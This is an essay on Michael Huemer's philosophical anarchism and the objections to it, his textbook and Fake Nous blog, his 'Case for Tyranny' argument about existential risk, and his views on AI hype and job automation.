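In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer concludes that intuitionists should probably reject many common-sense moral beliefs. But in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he relies on moral premises that almost everyone accepts. In a passage that Econlib (2013) reprinted, he says that "revisionary political views emerge out of common sense moral views."

Huemer likes to start with a story, recounted in a University of Colorado Boulder profile (2011). You live in a neighborhood full of crime, and nobody is doing anything about it. So you hunt down criminals and lock them in your basement. Later, you bill your neighbors for your services and threaten to lock up anyone who won't pay. Most people find this outrageous, even though you have only punished crime and collected taxes, as a basic government does.

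If the government may do something that you may not, it must have political authority. Huemer divides this authority into legitimacy, the state's right to make laws and enforce them by coercion, and obligation, the citizen's duty to obey. Both are supposed to be largely independent of a law's content, so that you should obey even a bad law because it is the law.

In *What If There Is No Authority?*, a Fake Nous post from May 2026, he reduces the argument to three premises:

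1. It is wrong to coerce people without a good reason, such as consent, self-defense, the defense of others or the prevention of something much worse.
2. Almost everything that governments do is coercive, because they back their laws with threats of force.
3. No state has authority.

It follows that most of what governments do is wrong. Huemer's argument does not depend on a general theory of rights, and he rejects the absolute rights that some libertarians rely on. In his replies on Cato Unbound, he admits, "I do not have a theory of property at all." He just thinks that it is wrong to rob people to fund a favorite charity, and that most Democrats would agree if someone tried to do it to them.

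### Four attempts to justify the state

Most people would resist the third premise, so Huemer goes through the usual accounts of where authority comes from.

The simplest argument for political authority is that we have agreed to obey, but Huemer points out that he hasn't. Some people answer that he agreed by staying in the country. This assumes that the state has the right to make him leave, which is part of what they are trying to prove. A gangster could say in the same way that the shopkeepers on his street had agreed to pay for protection by not moving. A 2013 Cato Institute review highlights two further conditions on real agreements: there must be a reasonable way to opt out, and an explicit "no" must override any implied "yes." Taxes fail both, since you still owe them after saying that you don't agree.

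Huemer also rejects the argument that the state has authority because we *would* agree to it. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would consent if awake, but only because the patient can't be asked and didn't refuse the operation beforehand, whereas the state could ask us. Other philosophers appeal to what reasonable people would accept under ideal conditions, which Practical Ethics (2013), an Oxford blog, explains as being well informed, rational, unbiased and willing to compromise. Huemer doubts that such people would all agree on a government. Even if they would, that wouldn't justify coercion, just as an employer may not force you to accept an excellent job offer, however unreasonable you are to turn it down.

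Democracy doesn't do much to justify political authority either. If five of your friends vote to rob you and three vote against, they still have no right to rob you. And in an actual democracy, many people don't vote, and those who do mostly choose representatives, who may break their promises.

The appeal to consequences is harder to dismiss, because Huemer accepts that disasters can justify coercion. He imagines a sinking lifeboat whose passengers refuse to bail. He argues that you may force them to bail at gunpoint, but you may not force them to pray to Poseidon or give $50 to your friend Sally. By the same reasoning, if society would collapse without a state, the state may do what is needed to prevent the collapse, but it may not also subsidize farmers or ban drugs. The emergency justifies the coercion, and anybody with a sound plan could claim the same right.

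Tom Palmer, a libertarian who admired the book, thought that Huemer had overlooked coordination. It doesn't matter which side of the road we drive on, but we all have to pick the same one, and somebody may have to enforce the choice. Huemer answers that people often coordinate without force, as when manufacturers settle on a few kinds of screw head or speakers settle on what words mean. He adds that few laws exist to solve coordination problems. Huemer's argument that your obedience makes no difference because others will obey anyway also bothered Palmer, who thought it sounded like an excuse for free riding.

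The philosopher Nicole Hassoun, who defends the state from the left, suggests in Cato Unbound's *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (2013) that a state could have the right to rule even if its subjects need not obey every rule. This would remove the strangest part of authority, the duty to obey bad laws. But the state would still need a justification for imprisoning people, just as the vigilante would need one for locking his neighbors in his basement.

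### Can everyone be wrong about authority?

Most people find it obvious that the police may do things that a vigilante may not. By Huemer's own principle, this intuition should give them some justification for believing in authority, even if they can't say where that authority comes from. After all, he doesn't ask people to explain why torture is wrong before they believe that it is.

He has two answers. First, almost everyone agrees that authority, unlike the wrongness of torture, needs some basis, and people quickly see what is wrong with each proposed basis. Second, psychological biases, to which he devotes a chapter, would make us believe in authority even if there were none. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, for example, ordinary people gave a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because the experimenter told them to. This shows that people defer too much. It doesn't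 follow that nobody deserves any deference, but the mere feeling that we must obey becomes weaker evidence for authority.

Another objection is that the whole case depends on an analogy between states and individuals. Hassoun argues that different rules can apply to different agents, and that letting the state set the limits of property leaves everyone else free to act within those limits. Huemer replies that his opponents must explain why any difference they point out matters. That's fair, but he mostly considers the proposed differences one at a time. If the vigilante published his rules, gave his prisoners fair trials, stood for election every four years and was all that kept the neighborhood from civil war, he would look much less outrageous, even though none of these things would excuse him by itself.

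Palmer also worried that intuitions vary, so an argument based on American ones might not work elsewhere. Huemer says his premise is only that one shouldn't attack, rob or enslave people without a good reason, and that anyone who finds this too parochial would have to object to all of political philosophy. He also found a passage in which Palmer appeals to the same intuition by comparing a tax collector to an armed robber.

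One reader of the May 2026 post asked why preventing homelessness and untreated illness isn't a good enough reason to take some of a rich person's spending money. Hassoun had made a similar case in 2013, starting from a woman named Samantha who lived by picking through a garbage dump in the Philippines. Huemer replied to Hassoun that his case is much weaker against aid to the desperately poor abroad than against most other programs, and that some such aid may be justified. Another reader of the post pointed out that most people would also object to a private citizen who locked up a murderer for life. If so, judging the state by the standards for individuals also rules out prisons, and therefore Huemer's minimal state. He holds that anyone may use force to protect rights, but common-sense morality approves of vigilantism less than his argument requires.

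### Law without a state

Huemer says that his disagreement with minimal-state libertarians is about facts. They expect a society without a state to be chaotic, and he argues in the second half of the book that it need not be.

In the system Huemer defends, individuals or neighborhood associations would hire protection agencies, many of which would operate in the same area. People with a dispute would take it to a private arbitrator, and the arbitrators' decisions would build up into a body of law, as judges' decisions did in English common law. Huemer (2026) returned to the subject on July 4 in *Law & Order Without Government*. His main argument for the system is that customers could fire a security company that did a bad job, whereas a police force that lets crime rise is likely to get a bigger budget. He concedes that people can leave a country too, but argues that the harder it is to switch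 providers, the worse a provider can treat them.

An obvious objection is that the agencies would fight each other. Huemer replies that fighting is the most expensive way to settle a dispute. Agencies would therefore require their customers to accept arbitration and would drop those who kept starting trouble, because defending them would mean charging everyone else more. Robert Nozick, the best-known philosophical defender of the minimal state, had argued that the strongest agency would attract everybody's business and turn into a state. Huemer thinks this wouldn't happen if agencies competed on price and service rather than by fighting. He may well be right about a market that is already peaceful, but his argument is less reassuring about the first few years, when an agency might calculate that one short war would be worth the expense.

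For people who distrust big companies, Huemer describes a corporation that has trillions of dollars in revenue, a monopoly, and armed men who make customers buy its product. He asks whether they would feel better about it if every adult got one voting share. Hassoun replies that companies abuse people too, and that someone like Samantha couldn't afford a decent protection agency. She also brings up Somalia. Huemer says it is unfair to compare Somalia with the United States, and that it should be compared with its neighbors or its own former government.

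Some anarchists are also unconvinced. In C4SS's *Political Authority With a Good Sense of Huemer (Part 2 of 2)*, a left-wing market anarchist considers the book the strongest case for anarcho-capitalism but still finds it insufficient. Huemer (2025) argues in *The Right Anarchy* that capitalist anarchism is better than socialist anarchism. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Michael Huemer's Defense of Anarchy*, Christopher Morris is sympathetic to anarchism and thinks philosophers should take it more seriously. But he says it is easy to describe a possible world without states, and finds the case for actually living in one "rather weak." In *Michael Huemer's Libertarianism*, the economist Miles Kimball is drawn to Huemer's ethical ideals but unsure about his practical solution.

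### Defense against other states

An economist sympathetic to anarchism, writing at Econlib (2016), names the threat of invasion as the main obstacle to becoming an anarchist, and notes that David Friedman, himself an anarchist, had identified the same problem. The economist became slightly more hopeful after reading that volunteers in Estonia train to fight as insurgents if Russia invades.

Huemer takes up the problem in *Defense Without Government*, a post from July 2026 based on a chapter of the book. He claims only that an anarchist society needn't be much easier to conquer than one with a government. Guerrillas beat the United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and France in Algeria. A conqueror can rule through an existing government but would have to build one in a stateless country. When Huemer checked, fifteen countries had no military. The largest, Costa Rica, abolished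 its army in 1948 and has been at peace since. He also found no evidence that heavily armed countries fight fewer wars.

These examples are weaker than they look, because most of them involve support or protection from a state. The Viet Cong had the North Vietnamese army on their side, and the Afghan fighters had American weapons. The United States has undertaken to defend three of the fifteen countries, Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Huemer himself recommends starting an anarchist society among liberal democracies, which rarely attack each other. He says that in New Hampshire it would have nothing to fear except the US government, but that is a serious threat.

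A reader of the post added that defense is a public good. An army that keeps invaders out also protects neighbors who didn't pay for it, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay. Private police have less of this problem because they can decline calls from nonpayers.

Huemer's last argument is that keeping an army is dangerous too. Only governments have ever killed more than a million people or destroyed an entire city, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at about one in three. Huemer expects that if some technology kills everyone, the US government will probably have invented it, because it has the most money. This is a strong reason to want all governments to disarm, but a weaker reason for one country to go first, since the others would keep their weapons.

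## Writing for general readers: the textbook, Fake Nous and AI

When Huemer went on the job market, he wanted to be a famous philosopher, "spreading the truth far and wide," as he put it in his 2021 interview with Cliff Sosis. Few people outside universities read academic papers, so he also writes for readers with no training in philosophy.

### The textbook

*Knowledge, Reality, and Value* (2021) is Huemer's self-published introduction to philosophy. It begins with logic, fallacies and advice on being objective. In the preface, he tells readers why they should trust him: "I'm smart, I know a lot, and I'm not confused." Bryan Caplan started an online book club on it at Econlib in May 2021. He agreed with Huemer's description of himself and said he would discuss only the book's mistakes, since going through everything Huemer got right would take months.

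Huemer and Caplan disagreed about whether the truth is good for you. Huemer thinks true beliefs are almost always useful, whatever your goals are. You waste a trip if you are wrong about which stores sell burritos, and perhaps your life if you are wrong about philosophy. Caplan called this a major overstatement. He argued that most of our beliefs have little to do with our practical goals, so we can be wrong about them without harm. He added that people who believe unpopular truths tend to say so, which makes others dislike those people. Huemer's career gives Caplan some support, since Huemer thinks his political views would make it harder for him to change jobs.

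Caplan still accepts a moral duty to seek the truth even when the consequences are bad. A reader asked why this should apply to ordinary people, who can't affect most of the things they have opinions about. Caplan answered on Econlib in June that, at a minimum, you should try to believe whatever is most likely given the information you have. He pointed out that we would all take "you believe whatever makes you feel best" as a harsh criticism.

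Caplan also noticed a conflict in Huemer's advice about arguments. Huemer recommends premises that nearly everyone shares and advises against "subjective" ones, which require a judgment call and can't be decisively established. But nearly everyone shares some subjective premises, such as that being mean to children is worse than being mean to adults. This matters more than Caplan suggested, because Huemer's case against the state depends on such premises, including that it is wrong to rob people to fund a charity. Huemer did say to avoid subjective premises only "as much as possible," and avoiding them may not be possible in ethics.

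Some of their other disputes were about logic. Philosophers call an argument valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "The sky is blue, therefore 7 = 7" is both valid and sound, because the sky is blue and 7 = 7 can't be false. Huemer hates this usage, since in ordinary English both words suggest that nothing is wrong with the argument. Caplan replied that we need some way to separate false premises from bad reasoning, and that he knows of no better words.

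Huemer also wasn't sure he had ever seen anyone affirm the consequent, which means arguing that A must be true because A implies B and B is true. Caplan said he came across an example about a day after reading this but had forgotten what it was. One reader guessed that Huemer spends too much time with people who know not to make this mistake.

Caplan gave his strongest praise to a passage against relativism about truth. Huemer argues that if all beliefs are equally good, there is no point in thinking carefully about any of them.

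### Fake Nous

Huemer told Sosis that his mission on the blog is the same as his mission as a professor, "to promote rational thinking." He also writes there about whatever he has recently been thinking about. *Nous* is a Greek word for the intellect. He chose the name Fake Nous partly because people were talking about "fake news" at the time, and partly to set his blog apart from the philosophy journal *Noûs* and the blog Daily Nous, which he finds too full of academic gossip.

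He was writing Fake Nous at fakenous.net by July 2020, and Sosis still referred to it by that address in October 2021. He probably moved it to the newsletter platform Substack around then, since Reletter's *Fake Noûs* entry of November 2026 lists the newsletter as five years old. The entry also lists 473 issues, which would take nine years at one a week, so the total probably includes posts from the old site.

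Huemer wrote in *Fake Noûs* in May 2026 that the blog had over 15,000 subscribers, and according to Reletter hundreds of them pay. His co-author on the blog is Iskra Fileva, a philosophy professor who also blogs for *Psychology Today*. Huemer and Fileva (2026) published a post every Saturday from mid-May to the start of August, ten by him and two by her. Hers were about what we want out of life and whether we should want to die. Several of his were about anarchism, but the one readers liked most, by a wide margin, was about progressive intellectuals. Posts from that autumn are about whether sets exist, what space is made of, and what is wrong with Cornell University.

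### "The Case for Tyranny"

For years Huemer did not think there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny*, posted on July 11, 2020, he presented one that he could not answer and asked his readers for help. He admits he chose the title to attract clicks. The argument supports a state that interferes a great deal in people's lives, but not concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government.

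It starts with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of killing us all this century would then have an expected loss of 100 million lives, yet most people would laugh at anyone who worried about it. Huemer predicts that our species will die out by ignoring risks until it is too late to stop them. People also laughed it off when he mentioned on Facebook that the US president can order a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason.

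Freedom is relevant because, Huemer says, freer societies have more crime. He says the Soviet bloc had very little because the state was always spying on people. One reader doubted the official statistics. Another said his parents had found almost no violent crime on their travels there, but a huge amount of bribery and theft of state property. Huemer thinks freedom has so far been well worth the extra crime because individual criminals couldn't do that much damage. Terrorists have killed thousands of people at most, and only governments could kill more.

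He expects technology to change this. As it advances, people can do more at less cost, and they can nearly always use it for evil as well as good. Jet fuel can fly passengers across an ocean or destroy a skyscraper, and an AI system that can find ways to save lives can also find ways to kill. If this continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily. Huemer doesn't know how, but he imagines, for example, an affordable genetic engineering device that an amateur could use to make a cute kitten, or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and is as deadly as AIDS.

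Huemer argues that once anyone can destroy the world, someone will. He assumes only that people vary, not that they are evil. In a population of eight billion, if one person in a billion wanted to do it, there would be eight such people.

He considers three remedies. Governments could tightly control the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons. Huemer does not object in principle to some such controls, and told Sosis that nobody should be free to publish plans for an atomic bomb. But as the number of dangerous technologies grows, it becomes harder to foresee every way someone might try to kill everyone. We could build defenses, but we would again have to know what to defend against, and it is usually cheaper to destroy things than to protect them. When the Soviets were considering a missile shield, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told them that America would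 respond by building more missiles, which cost less than the means of stopping them. Finally, we could monitor everybody at all times, especially government officials, so that others could step in as soon as someone started trying to destroy the world. Huemer also lists a fourth option, "A better alternative," but leaves it blank.

He saw problems with most of his readers' suggestions. Some recommended better moral education. Huemer replied that culture already trains people not to murder and evolution has made them want to live, yet murders and suicides still happen. Both are rare, but not rare enough if any of 8 billion people can kill all the others. Another reader wanted to put monitoring software in dangerous machines instead of watching people, but Huemer thought people would find ways to disable it. He agreed that a civilization spread over many planets would be very hard to wipe out,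 but we seem much closer to being able to kill everyone on this planet than to settling any others.

Several readers objected that the state itself is an existential risk, a point Huemer usually makes himself. He granted that governments create such risks, but he thought individuals would be far more dangerous with the same technology. Almost everyone wants the species to survive, so a large group is unlikely to decide to destroy it unless its members were selected for being crazy. He was nearly certain that if every individual could make that decision, we would all be dead within a year.

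One reader noticed that Huemer relies in *The Problem of Political Authority* on defense being easier than attack, but says the opposite here. The two claims may be compatible. A conqueror needs to hold a country and get something out of it, and guerrillas can make that very difficult. A person who wants everyone dead needs to succeed only once.

Another reader complained that Huemer had left out the harm tyranny would do. If tyranny made 100 trillion future lives half as good, that would be as bad as losing 50 trillion of them. This is a good reason not to introduce it early or for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. But if we would otherwise almost certainly die out, 100 trillion lives half as good are still much better than none.

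Huemer can't easily dismiss the argument, because his own political theory allows coercion to prevent disasters, and a world in which anyone could release a plague would be a lot like the sinking lifeboat in his example. He could still deny that the state has any special authority, since anybody with a workable plan would have the same right to enforce it. But he would find it harder to recommend doing without a state, because competing protection agencies would struggle to monitor everyone on Earth.

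Huemer told his readers that the realistic question, for now, was which policies the existing government should follow. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2021, he called the problem the strongest argument for keeping the state. He was interested in the novelist Neal Stephenson's idea of "distributed monitoring," but he wasn't ready to recommend it.

### Is AI over-hyped?

In "The Case for Tyranny," AI is just one of the tools that a murderous person might use. Huemer is a mind-body dualist, but that doesn't settle the separate question of whether an AI could have a mind. A dualist could think either that the right sort of machine would have a non-physical mind or that no machine would.

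The 2020 argument doesn't depend on when the dangerous technologies arrive. Huemer has been skeptical that AI will change the world soon. In *Is AI Over-Hyped?*, which he published no later than January 2026, he answered yes. He titled the first skeptical section "It Couldn't Very Well Be Under-Hyped," presumably because some people were already predicting changes about as large as anyone could imagine, though that wouldn't show that they were wrong.

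In *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype*, an admirer who had read all of Huemer's books, papers and articles argued against him from two trends. The length of the tasks AI can do consistently, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a system that can do a four-hour task now could do one lasting three working weeks in about three years. The number of AI models that can be run had also been growing 25-fold each year. So even if AI only reached the level of a human researcher and then stopped improving, it would be like multiplying the number of researchers by 25 every year.

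The critic doesn't predict doom, and agrees that people worry too much about some things, such as AI's water use. But even if AI takes 40 years instead of five to replace most researchers, the critic expects this to "massively upend the world."

Trends can stop, and Huemer could point out that much of a researcher's work doesn't consist of well-specified tasks. But if the critic is right, the problem Huemer raised in 2020 becomes more urgent, because AI that speeds up research may also lead sooner to the technologies he fears.

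### Jobs and wages

Huemer is more optimistic about automation than most people who expect less from AI. On May 16, 2026, he posted *In Praise of Job Destruction*, in which he says his only worry about AI and white-collar work is that AI might not be good enough to destroy many jobs.

In the Middle Ages, over 90% of people were farmers. Now under 5% are, and one farmer can produce about as much as 100 medieval ones. If better machines caused lasting unemployment, Huemer says, around 85% of people should be out of work. Instead, people found other things to do and became much richer. He compares the fear of job losses to the idea that a child who breaks a shopkeeper's window helps the economy by giving work to the glazier. But the shopkeeper then has less to spend on other things, and society has lost a window.

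Huemer uses Say's Law, the principle that the total supply of goods and services equals the total demand for them, to explain why machines haven't left most people unemployed. He suggests ignoring money, which only helps people exchange one useful thing for another. What people can buy depends on what they have to offer in return, so when they produce more, they can buy more. Businesses that produce more can afford to pay people for whatever still needs doing. Huemer grants that demand can fall short for a while if people hold on to their money while prices and wages are slow to adjust, but he thinks this effect is fairly small. He also grants that some people may end up worse off, especially when only one industry improves.

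Huemer thinks some people defend new technology the wrong way, by listing the jobs it will create, such as repairing harvesters or checking an AI's answers for mistakes. A harvester that needs a lot of repairs is a worse harvester, and ideally a new technology would create no jobs of that kind. It should create jobs by making society richer, which raises demand for all the work people still do.

But Say's Law doesn't determine whose work people will demand. If robots make most things, much of the income will go to the robots' owners, who might spend it on goods that other robots make. Huemer also needs the claim that people can always think of something useful for other people to do. This has been true so far, but so far machines have been able to do only some jobs. He says that as machines approach being able to do everything, the value of an hour of human labor "approaches infinity." That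 might be right for work that only people can do, but if a machine can do your job equally well for a dollar an hour, employers have little reason to pay you more.

A reader of the post offered a better reason to expect that there will still be jobs for people. A doctor who is excellent at making appointments still hires a receptionist, because the doctor's time is better spent on patients. Similarly, an AI can do only so much at once, so it would make sense to leave some jobs to people even if the AI could do all of them better. Those jobs might not pay well, however.

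Huemer says it would be "amazing" if AI replaced every human job, though he doesn't expect it to. He argues that if no human work could add anything of value, scarcity would be over and nobody would need to charge for anything. But land and energy could still be scarce even if robots did all the work.

He has a similar answer to people who fear that a few AI owners will take all the wealth and leave everyone else to starve. If Sam Altman and Elon Musk kept everything their robots made, the rest of us could go on growing food and making clothes for each other. And if robot farms put human farmers out of business, people must be buying the robots' food, so they must be able to afford it. But the farmers can go back to farming only if they still have land, and the robots' owners might have bought it.

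Huemer ends with graphs of wages in England since 1200, median US wages since 1979 and US unemployment since 1948. Wages have risen, and unemployment has not increased over the long term. He adds that financial markets and economists generally expect moderate rather than explosive growth over the next few years.

If AI's owners were starting to collect most of the new wealth, though, Huemer's graphs of wages and unemployment might not show it. Wages can rise while workers' share of total income falls, as long as total income grows fast enough.
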